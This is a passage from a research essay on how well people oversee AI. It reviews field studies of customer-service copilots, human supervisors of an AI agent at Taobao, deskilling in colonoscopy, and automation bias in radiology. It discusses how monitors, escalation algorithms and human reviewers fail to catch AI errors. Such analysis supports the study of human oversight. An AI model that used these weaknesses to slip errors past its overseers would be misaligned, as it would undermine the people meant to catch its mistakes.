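Some of the pattern may be regression to the mean. Some workers in the lowest fifth had probably just had a bad month and would have improved without help, and some in the highest fifth had probably been lucky. Comparing workers with controls from the same fifth would correct for this, but the published results include no separate time trend for each fifth. The estimated gain for the lowest fifth, 0.81 points, is also almost identical to the raw rise in those workers' ratings, from 2.18 to 2.98. Brynjolfsson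 and colleagues found no strong sign of the same problem when they checked their own data, so the direction of the Alibaba results is believable, but their size may not be. Regression to the mean is a less likely explanation for the rise in repeat contacts among the top fifth, because Ni and colleagues did not sort workers by repeat contacts.

They think the assistant disrupted the best workers' routine. Taobao's workers handle several chats at once, and the best workers who used the assistant spent more time in other customers' chats. These workers replied more slowly later in a chat, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes.

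Ni and colleagues argue against over-reliance as the explanation, because the top fifth used fewer suggestions than the bottom fifth. They add that all groups used suggestions selectively, more often when the assistant's category for the problem matched the one the worker recorded at the end of the chat. But the difference was small. The bottom fifth used the suggestion in 40.4% of chats where the categories matched and 37.0% where they did not, compared with 19.7% and 15.5% for the top fifth.

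If a mismatch counts as an error by the assistant, the earlier formula for the value of an approval applies, with the first figure as s and the second as 1 − c:

lowest fifth: 40.4 ÷ 37.0 = 1.09

highest fifth: 19.7 ÷ 15.5 = 1.27

A worker's decision to use a suggestion therefore raised the odds that it was right by 9% in the lowest group and 27% in the highest. In the example of 100 cases, the unaided overseer's approval tripled those odds. The comparison is rough, because a mismatch could be the worker's mistake and a worker who ignores a suggestion has not necessarily judged it wrong. The calculation may even overstate the increases, since a worker misled by a wrong diagnosis might record it as the final category. A company that treated each suggestion sent as evidence that the assistant was right would therefore learn very little.

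The gap between pleasing customers and solving their problems appears in another study too. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a field experiment by Zhang and Narayandas with 138 workers. With AI suggestions, the workers replied 22% faster and wrote more empathetic, informative messages. But customers with repeat complaints, such as recurring delivery problems, were hardly any happier, because better messages could not fix the deliveries.

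### Coaching between calls

AI can also help train people between cases and leave them to do the work alone. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) studied this at a large European asset manager. Call-centre workers there already met one-to-one with a trainer about every two weeks to discuss three recorded calls. From May or July 2023, depending on the team, an AI tool gave trainers data on all of a worker's calls, including the topics, the time customers spent on hold and the worker's use of filler words such as "um" and hedges such as "maybe".

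The new training shortened calls by about 60 seconds (9%), after allowing for differences in experience. Calls became 17% shorter among the newest workers and 7% shorter among the rest. New workers left customers on hold for less time and improved on topics they had found difficult, while more experienced workers used fewer fillers and hedges. Customer satisfaction rose by about 5%, but the increase was only marginally significant, and customers rated only 7% of calls.

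In one respect this is better evidence than the outage test, because the tool gave workers no advice during calls, so the whole gain is in work they did by themselves. But the tool did far less than a modern assistant does. It sorted calls into categories the company had defined in advance and generated no advice. Trainers, who were former call-centre workers, decided what to pass on, and the workers had no direct access to the data. The study therefore supports teaching by people who have better information, but provides little evidence about teaching by a language model.

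The comparison group was also a single team, and it included many veterans who no longer took the standard training. Fouarge and colleagues got similar results without the veterans, so including them probably matters less.

Some lessons from this training would not suit an overseer. The company treated "maybe" and "I think" as flaws because they can undermine a customer's confidence. A reviewer who drops those words is no more accurate, and anyone who relies on the review loses a useful warning that the reviewer was unsure. The training method might carry over better. An AI tool could go through all of a reviewer's past decisions and a human trainer could pick out the instructive mistakes, provided someone had established which decisions were mistakes.

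### Supervising an AI agent

By August 2024, Taobao had an AI agent that talked to customers and could settle some standard requests without a person. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 17-day experiment in which Alibaba randomly divided 647 workers into two groups. The 302 workers in the treatment group supervised the agent's chats while handling other customers themselves. The other 345 handled all their chats without the agent.

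Supervisors could follow the AI agent's chats and take over whenever they wanted. A monitoring algorithm also passed a chat to the supervisor if it detected a request beyond the AI agent's abilities (a technical escalation) or a frustrated or doubtful customer (an emotional escalation). The algorithm is an assistant in the sense used here because it alerts the overseer when a chat may need attention.

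The AI agent triggered most of the interventions. Supervisors took over 7,195 of its 11,069 chats, but only 1,362 of those (19%) on their own initiative. Wang and colleagues matched each of the AI agent's chats with a similar one that a control-group worker had handled from start to finish. The table shows how the AI agent's chats differed.

| Who triggered the takeover | Share of the AI agent's chats | Customer rating | Repeat contacts within seven days |
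|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, for a technical problem | 44.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm, for customer frustration | 8.6% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |
| Supervisor | 12.3% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |
| No takeover | 35.0% | −0.86 | No clear change |

People were good at rescuing chats after technical failures, though these chats took longer than if a person had handled them from the start. They were much less successful when they took over after the algorithm had detected frustration. Wang and colleagues attribute this largely to timing, because those takeovers came late in the chat, while supervisors who acted on their own initiative stepped in earlier.

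The matching can't fully support that explanation. It used the type of issue and facts about the customer and the worker, but could not account for how the conversation went. It therefore compared frustrated customers with customers who were mostly not frustrated, which makes the rescue look worse than it was. Supervisors may also have chosen chats they thought they could save.

The same weakness makes the last row more striking, because it covers chats in which neither the algorithm nor the supervisor stepped in. These should have been the AI agent's best chats, but customers rated them 0.86 points below comparable chats with a person. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked the AI agent's style, since customers did not return with the same problem any more often. The supervisors were right to leave these chats alone if the standard is whether customers had to return, but they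 missed a great deal if it is customer ratings. Nobody independently judged which chats needed a person, so we cannot calculate a catch rate for the experiment.

Supervisors also put less effort into a chat when frustration was the reason they took over. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with about 10 in other takeovers. A language model graded their messages and marked them lower for seeking information, proposing solutions and taking the initiative, but about the same for empathy. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers try less because they know how hard it is to turn a bad experience around. That is plausible, but supervisors may also have had less left to ask or offer late in a chat.

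The way Alibaba paid workers may have weakened supervision more generally. When workers handled harder requests themselves, Alibaba multiplied their pay by a bonus for quality. For requests that the AI agent could take, Alibaba apparently paid by volume alone, whether the worker or the agent finished the chat. This gave supervisors little financial reason to watch the agent closely, though it can't explain why they tried harder in some takeovers than in others.

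They seem to have shifted their attention to their own customers. They switched away from those chats less often and earned ratings 0.09 points higher on them than the control group. Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency predicts something like this. Ratings fell by 0.41 points on requests the AI agent could take, but these made up only 5.8% of all chats. Across all chats, service became about 3% faster with no significant change in quality, so a manager who looked only at the totals would have missed the fall in ratings.

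Alibaba could instead have some workers supervise full-time. Wang and colleagues expect these specialists to notice trouble sooner, but think they might gradually lose their knowledge of customers' problems because they would no longer handle them from start to finish. They would also spend their days dealing with customers the AI agent had already annoyed. As AI agents improve, ordinary supervisors may gradually end up in much the same position, like the operators in Bainbridge's plants.

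### From serving customers to checking an AI

The learning in these studies probably depends on quick feedback. A support worker who tries a suggested question finds out within minutes whether it helps. Someone who approves a false fact-check or insecure code may never find out, and so can't learn which of the assistant's habits are worth copying. Companies could provide some of this feedback by auditing a sample of approvals and telling reviewers what they missed.

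Novices at the American company were also relying on human judgment, because the assistant had learned from skilled workers' chats, many of which were written before it existed. An assistant that shares a base model with the overseen model would pass on something closer to that model's own judgment. Large gains for novices in customer service are therefore no reason to expect similar gains in catch rate.

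Convergence also affects the two jobs differently. Customers benefit when every support worker gives the best known answer to a login problem, but reviewers of AI-written code are more useful when they look for different flaws.

The losses among the best workers may carry over to reviewers more easily than the gains. The suggested causes are distraction, divided attention and the convenience of accepting an adequate answer, and reviewers face all three.

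Complaints from dissatisfied customers gave both Taobao's supervisors and the algorithm a sign of trouble that did not depend on the AI agent's own account. Many overseers of AI will not have this advantage, because a false sentence or a subtle bug produces no complaint, at least until someone relies on it.

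## Whether unaided skill fades after working with AI

A doctor who misses a growth in a patient's bowel gets no complaint either, at least until a cancer appears years later. For that reason, oversight is more like colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, than like customer service. The doctor searches a long stretch of mostly healthy tissue for something small and easy to miss, while software marks suspicious spots on the screen. A code reviewer with an AI critic works in much the same way. The outage test at the American call centre showed only that support workers stayed fast without their assistant, but colonoscopy records show what doctors find without the software.

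### Nineteen doctors in Poland

Doctors look mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer and that they can usually remove on the spot. Clinics can't count the adenomas a doctor misses, because nobody knows how many a patient has. Instead, they record the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with high rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, think this is probably because the rate reflects how carefully and completely a doctor inspects the bowel.

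Let p be the share of patients who have an adenoma and d the chance that the doctor finds at least one in such a patient. Then

adenoma detection rate = p × d

Only d depends on the doctor, and it corresponds to an overseer's catch rate.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres installed detection software in November and December 2021. It left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change. Doctors still did some examinations without the software because the centres were taking part in a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average.

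The adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference. Only four doctors had a higher rate afterwards. If 40% of the patients in each period had an adenoma, the doctors' chance of finding one in a patient who had one fell from 71% to 56%.

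### Did the software cause the fall?

That calculation assumes that p stayed the same, which the study can't confirm. Unlike the call-centre study, which included workers without the assistant, it had no comparison group of centres that never got the software, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the result.

The mix of patients may have changed, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. If the doctors' skill had stayed the same, the share of patients with an adenoma would have had to fall from 40% to about 32% to produce the same result. The recorded differences between the patients don't obviously support such a large fall. The later patients were slightly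 younger, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas. However, the centres had no recorded reason for the examination in more than a third of cases, so the adjustment could easily have missed a relevant difference.

The doctors may also have been more hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera back out. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important omission. Zhou also finds it unclear whether the trial had randomly assigned all the later patients who were examined without AI.

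With the software switched on, the Polish doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of examinations. In a separate randomised trial, the same software had raised the detection rate by about a fifth, so if the doctors had become worse only when they worked unaided, their rate with the software should have been around 34%. Detection therefore seems to have fallen at least as much in examinations with AI as in those without it. A change in the patients would explain this, as would a general decline in how carefully doctors searched, if the software could not make up for it.

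Budzyń and colleagues favour the explanation that the doctors' unaided skill declined. They argue that randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison group have often used it on other days and their unaided work has suffered. If so, the expected 34% is too high and the clue is weaker. Zhou replies that each trial would have to be checked to see whether those doctors had used AI.

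The fall was also uneven. The five women among the doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique takes this as a sign that the best performers are most at risk. The larger falls there may just be regression to the mean, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge, though that doesn't explain why rates fell at all four centres.

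Even if the software was responsible, a lapse of attention is a more plausible explanation than lost knowledge, because doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when detection software was on. The lapse would count as deskilling, in the sense of a lasting fall in skill, only if it continued after the software was withdrawn, and the study did not include a period after its withdrawal.

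### The letters and the reply

The journal published letters about the study in December 2025. In one, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that the doctors were undergoing "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and give more attention to the rest. A doctor might spend less effort scanning each frame for small growths and more on exposing hidden folds of the bowel or deciding which growths matter.

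The results are compatible with this. Doctors found 0.063 advanced adenomas per examination, compared with 0.062 before, and eight cancers, compared with six. But they found so few that the true change in advanced adenomas could be anything from a fall of about half to a rise of about half. Van de Sande and colleagues accept that reallocation becomes unsafe if nobody preserves the skills needed when the software fails or misleads. They want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. An overseer's whole job is to notice when the machine is wrong, so an overseer has less room for reallocation than a doctor.

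In another of the letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry about trainees and about sessile serrated lesions, growths that look quite different from ordinary adenomas and do not count toward the detection rate. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that the effect could be larger for these lesions because finding them takes more mental effort. They also describe the original study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for clinical studies to establish whether the effect is real.

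### Two studies that found no loss

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed doctors at one hospital in Yokohama, Japan, from 2021 to 2023. The hospital put detection software in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They tracked the doctors' detection with a running total, whose slope changes when a doctor starts to find adenomas more or less often.

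Doctors' detection without AI did not decline. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the software was introduced improved at unaided examinations, and those with lower rates stayed about the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this reassuring but notes that the study team included developers of detection software.

Some doctors would presumably have improved over the three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. Doctors also found 31 invasive cancers without the software and only 16 with it. Henry and East suspect that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. *Reply to Henry and East*, from Okumura's team, answers that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so software that mainly helps with small growths would hardly have affected whether doctors saw them. It attributes the difference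 to something about the patients that the matching missed. This is a reasonable defence of the software, but it weakens the study as evidence about skill, because if the patients in the two groups differed this much, changes in who went to which room could also have masked a decline.

The other study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), measured how doctors performed after AI was removed. Thirteen doctors in Norway did a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Before the study, seven of them had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth that looked five millimetres or larger, which requires no laboratory test.

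| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the software. Their later patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. After adjustment for such differences, these doctors' final detection rate was about the same as their first. The experienced doctors hardly changed, with three having a lower rate at the end and three a higher one.

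This is the best evidence so far against lasting deskilling in colonoscopy, though it doesn't rule deskilling out. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one is still possible. The final phase also gave the doctors months of unaided practice, during which a temporary loss could have disappeared.

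Pedersen and colleagues suggest that unaided detection drops while doctors are using AI on other days and recovers once they stop. This would reconcile their result with that of the Polish study, which Yuichi Mori also worked on. But the Japanese doctors also moved between rooms with and without the software, and their unaided detection held up. If alternating lowered detection, the drop should have appeared there too, unless three years of learning offset it. A change in the Polish patients would explain all three results more simply.

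Press coverage has focused more on the Polish finding. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a *Nature* article published two weeks after the Norwegian study, presents the Polish result as an example of how quickly AI can erode ability and does not mention the Norwegian one.

### Losing a skill and never forming it

All of these doctors could already do a colonoscopy. Someone who learns the job with AI from the start has less skill to lose, but may never become as good as people who learned without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes people who use AI to apply a skill they already have from people whose skill is still forming. The same person can be in both positions, like an experienced programmer learning an unfamiliar language.

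If K₀ is what someone can do unaided at the start and K₁ what they can do unaided after a period of using AI, then

loss = K₀ − K₁

shortfall = K₁ of a similar person who learned without AI − K₁

Suppose a trainee reviewer's catch rate rises from 20% to 50% in a year of working with an assistant, but would have reached 70% without it. The trainee's skill hasn't declined, but it is 20 percentage points lower than it would have been. The employer will see only the improvement unless it compares the trainee with people who learned without the assistant.

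Pedersen and colleagues' less experienced doctors may be an example. Their examinations in the final phase took place, on average, about 17 months after those in the first, yet their adjusted detection rate was no higher. If doctors at that stage normally keep improving, the software may have held them back. But Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' rates levelled off after about 300 colonoscopies, so these doctors may have had little room to improve. Without a group of trainees who never had the software, the study doesn't show which explanation is right.

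### Programmers learning a new library

Randomised experiments can measure a shortfall in skill by having one group learn with AI and another without. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week but did not know Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programs. Such programs do other work while they wait for something to finish. The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. All could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could see their code and would write a correct solution if asked.

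The engineers then took a quiz without AI. It focused on finding bugs, reading code and understanding concepts, the skills that Anthropic, where the researchers worked, considers most important for overseeing AI-written code. Engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50%, while the others averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about bugs. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

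Engineers without the assistant made more mistakes, including some about the ideas behind Trio, and had to fix them. Anthropic thinks this is probably how they learned to find bugs. The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted most of the engineers who had the assistant into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | Engineers | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
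| Began with a few questions, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find bugs or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 engineers in the last three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as engineers without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. This doesn't prove that asking for explanations protects learning, because the engineers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. The groups were also tiny, and the quiz came straight after the task, so it is little evidence of what anyone remembered a month later.

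The engineers who asked the assistant to check their code are the most interesting group for oversight, because their arrangement is the most like coached review. They typed more of their code themselves than the engineers who handed over all the writing, but they were the slowest group and learned the least. With only four people in the group, that could easily be chance, so the arrangement deserves a proper experiment.

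### Answers and hints in school mathematics

Fan reports that Bastani and others (2025) randomly assigned about 1,000 high-school students to practise mathematics with unrestricted access to GPT-4, with a tutoring version of the same model that gave hints but not solutions, or with no AI. The students later took an exam without AI.

| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
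|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | No clear difference |

Both versions used the same model, so the difference seems to have come from the researchers' instructions. This is stronger evidence than the engineers' screen recordings, because students didn't choose their version. But the tutoring version only avoided the harm. Students more than doubled their practice scores with it and then did no better in the exam than students who had practised alone, so a school that judged the tutor by practice scores would have overestimated how much it helped students learn.

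*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in adults after only 10 to 15 minutes of working with AI. In the first experiment, some participants worked through 12 fraction problems with access to GPT-5, which already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

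Part of that gap arose because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed many weak participants from the group without AI but few from the other group, where the AI could supply the answers. Liu and colleagues corrected this in a second experiment by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, with 71% for those who had used AI and 77% for those who had not, and the difference in skipping was no longer clear. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, also found worse performance after the AI was removed.

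In the second experiment, 61% of people with access to the AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI, and those who had ignored the AI solved 89%. The groups had scored similarly on the first test, which makes it less likely that the people who asked for answers were already worse at fractions. They may still have been less willing to make an effort, especially since pay did not depend on correct answers.

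Fifteen minutes is too short a time for people to forget how to add fractions. The people with AI had less practice just before the test, and some gave up sooner. Liu and colleagues think they had come to expect immediate answers. An overseer could lose patience in the same way, and this impatience would look like deskilling on any test given right after the assistant was switched off. A test some days later would help to separate impatience from a lack of skill.

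### When people lose, keep or gain skill

The clearest loss of an established skill occurred among accountants who had used an automated accounting system, without AI, for more than ten years. Lenharo describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and others, which found that when the accountants no longer had the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. They had stopped doing the work altogether, whereas the doctors in Poland, Japan and Norway still guided the camera and looked at every image themselves, often with the software off. Long periods without any practice may therefore erode skill much more than using an assistant for part of the work.

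People who are still learning tend to do worse later if they are given finished answers. Fan reports two more cases. In an experiment by Barcaui with 120 people, those who studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who studied in the usual way. On a learning platform with 3.2 million recorded interactions, students spent less time after ChatGPT's release on problems that AI could solve, and their results rose on unsupervised work but fell on supervised work.

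People who get hints and explanations from AI mostly lose no unaided skill, as with the tutoring version of GPT-4, and sometimes they gain some. In another trial that Fan summarises, Contractor and Reyes found that students with access to AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later test without it, and kept most of that advantage a week later. The gain was concentrated among students who had used the AI to explain ideas. Students who had used it to write text lost their advantage once they no longer had access to the AI.

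The largest gain Fan reports came when the AI responded to people's own attempts. Kumar and others had 968 people practise expressing empathy while an AI assessed and guided them, and their skill improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures. Training with detection software may help doctors too. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with the software did better work later, but the study covered only six doctors, so a couple of talented trainees could have produced the result.

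An assistant can help too little. In a trial by Alsaiari and others with 329 students, those who got specific directions were much more likely to revise their work than those who got only questions to reflect on. Novices often did not know what to do with the questions. Fan points out that these trials randomised the kind of help, or access to it, but never how much of the thinking people did. The idea that people keep a skill if they do the thinking themselves explains the results well, but no experiment has tested it directly.

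The conditions that favour a gain are harder to arrange for overseers than for students. An assistant that shows its verdict first puts the overseer in the same position as the students who were given answers. One that responds only after the overseer gives a verdict is more like Kumar's, but it can teach well only if its feedback is right. A mathematics tutor can rely on known solutions, whereas an overseer's assistant may make the same mistakes that the overseer needs to learn to catch.

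## Whether assisted overseers notice when the system is wrong

Overseers who have kept all their skills still have to use them when the assistant's advice is wrong but looks no different from its good advice. The simplest way to test whether people do this is to give them advice that researchers know is wrong. Many of these experiments come from medicine, where the participants are usually professionals doing something close to their ordinary work.

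### Wrong advice about scans

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it themselves. The researchers made the first ten ratings correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

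| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced ones were especially likely to follow a suggestion that overstated the danger.

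Nobody rated the same mammograms without a suggestion, though, so the table doesn't show how much of the drop is over-reliance. Radiologists working alone would probably have scored below 80%, since the correct suggestions must have helped with some images. Some of the mistakes may also have mattered little to the patient. Categories 1 and 2 both mean a benign finding, and *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a similar simulation with trainee doctors, counts either as correct when the right answer is the other. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, considers the experiment well designed but warns against applying its percentages to real clinics, because the radiologists were reacting to a made-up system.

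Another experiment did include an unaided comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI's markings and once without. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the markings, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

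Experience therefore protected readers fully in one study and partly in the other. The aneurysm groups were so small that one unusually careful specialist could explain the difference. A marking may also be easier to reject than a BI-RADS category, because a reader can check whether anything is at the marked spot, while the category sums up a whole image.

### Doctors advised by language models

A BI-RADS category comes without reasons, but a language model can explain its diagnosis. The explanation might help a doctor find a mistake or make the mistake more convincing.

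*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which some doctors got error-free advice from a language model and others got advice that contained errors. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training and could choose whether to use the advice. Doctors given flawed advice scored 76%, and those given error-free advice scored 90%, according to Ashoo's account of the results published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026 (*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, 2026).

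Ashoo, a doctor, writes that the training made no difference. The trial can't establish that, because it had no untrained doctors for comparison, but it does show that 20 hours of training was not enough to prevent the loss. As with the mammograms, the trial compared how doctors did with good and bad advice, so we don't know how they would have done without AI.

The same team then tested whether a warning would help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which the doctors were again free to ignore. The researchers had put a clinically significant error into three of the six. A randomly chosen group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests, along with a score and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation.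 The scores and lights were based on the average of assessments by three language models from different families.

Doctors with the traffic-light warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three flawed cases, the gain was about 15 points on each. Qazi and colleagues suggest that such warnings could preserve clinical judgment. They may be right, but the doctors could also have gained by deferring to the traffic light instead of to ChatGPT. Errors that researchers plant are probably easier for other models to detect than errors that models tend to share. If all three models made the same error as ChatGPT, the light would be green and the doctor would have one more reason to accept the error.

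Without such warnings, catch rates can be very low. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which junior clinicians in simulated consultations detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, and did no better when the stakes were higher. About 13% of the clinicians detected none. The 15.8% rate is roughly half that of the coached overseer in the earlier example of 100 cases, which was meant to be a bad case. More senior doctors would presumably catch more. The figure doesn't show whether the clinicians trusted the AI too much or didn't know enough to recognise the errors.

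Ashoo divides checking into steps to explain why it is hard. A doctor can quickly confirm that a cited paper exists and contains the claim. It takes longer to judge whether the model has interpreted the paper correctly, for instance whether it has overlooked the kinds of patients the study excluded. Finally, the doctor must decide whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits this patient, which may mean doing most of the work the AI was supposed to save. An answer can fail at this last step even if every citation is accurate. The quotations that helped Jain and colleagues' raters mostly support the earlier steps. Those raters were checking single sentences, so they had little left to do after those steps.

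### Counting the same evidence twice

Planted errors may differ from the ones a system really makes. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, avoided this problem by using an AI's own predictions, right or wrong. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays, sometimes with the patient's clinical history, the AI's estimate of how likely each condition was, or both, and sometimes with neither. The AI was trained on more than 224,000 X-rays but did not use clinical histories. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers took the average opinion of five senior chest radiologists as the correct answer.

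The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates brought the radiologists' own estimates 18% closer to the AI's on average, but did not improve their average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%.

The AI's estimates had opposite effects in different cases, which the average does not show. They helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and hurt when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who on their own had been unsure, and hurt those who on their own had been confident that the condition was absent.

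Someone who combined evidence perfectly would not become less accurate, on average, by seeing more of it. The standard for combining it comes from Bayes' theorem:

odds after seeing both = odds beforehand × strength of the radiologist's evidence × strength of what the AI adds

The last term is easy to get wrong because the AI and the radiologist are looking at the same X-ray. Suppose one patient in ten has a certain lung disease, so the odds of disease are 1 to 9. A certain shadow appears on 80% of X-rays from patients with the disease and 20% of those from patients without it. Seeing the shadow multiplies the odds by 4 (80 ÷ 20), which makes them 4 to 9, a probability of 31%.

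Now suppose that the AI flags the disease whenever it detects that shadow, and at no other time. The flag, like the shadow, appears for 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it. A radiologist who treats it as separate evidence will multiply the odds by 4 again:

(1 ÷ 9) × 4 × 4 = 16 ÷ 9, a probability of 64%

But the flag means only that the X-ray has a shadow, which the radiologist already knew. It adds no new evidence, so the last term should be 1 and the probability should stay at 31%. By counting the shadow twice, the radiologist now believes that a disease is probably present when it is probably absent.

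The same mistake could explain why uncertain estimates do harm. Suppose a radiologist decides that a faint mark on another X-ray is harmless and puts the chance of disease at 5%. The AI puts it at 40%, entirely because of that mark. If one patient in ten has the disease, 40% is six times the usual odds. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as new evidence would multiply their own odds by six, raising the 5% to 24%, even though the AI has seen nothing that the radiologist missed.

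Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists actually combined the evidence with this equation:

log of final odds = d × log of odds from own evidence + b × log of the AI's multiplier

A perfect reasoner would set both b and d to 1 and use a multiplier that covers only what the AI adds. The radiologists' d was close to 1 and their b was smaller, so they gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own view. Agarwal and colleagues call this *automation neglect*, the opposite of automation bias, and they call the double counting *signal dependence neglect*. In the shadow example, a b of one half would reduce the second multiplier from 4 to 2 and the probability from 64% to 47%, still well above 31%.

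Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that if people's only error is giving the AI's advice too little weight, the advice can't make their decisions worse, because they still move in the right direction, just not far enough. The harm comes from counting information they share with the AI twice, so telling overseers to trust the assistant less would not fix the underlying problem. They need to know whether the assistant has information they don't.

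A fluent but false paragraph may persuade both the overseer and the AI assistant for the same reason. The assistant's approval then adds little evidence that the paragraph is true, but the overseer may feel that a second reader has confirmed it.

Agarwal and colleagues worked out who should decide each case, given the value of accuracy and the cost of a radiologist's time. In most cases it was best to leave the decision to the AI alone or to a radiologist who had not seen the AI's estimate. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's estimate with their own reading, it would be best to give many more cases to radiologists with AI help, so teaching them to do this would be useful, if anyone can find a way.

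### Answering what you know and copying the rest

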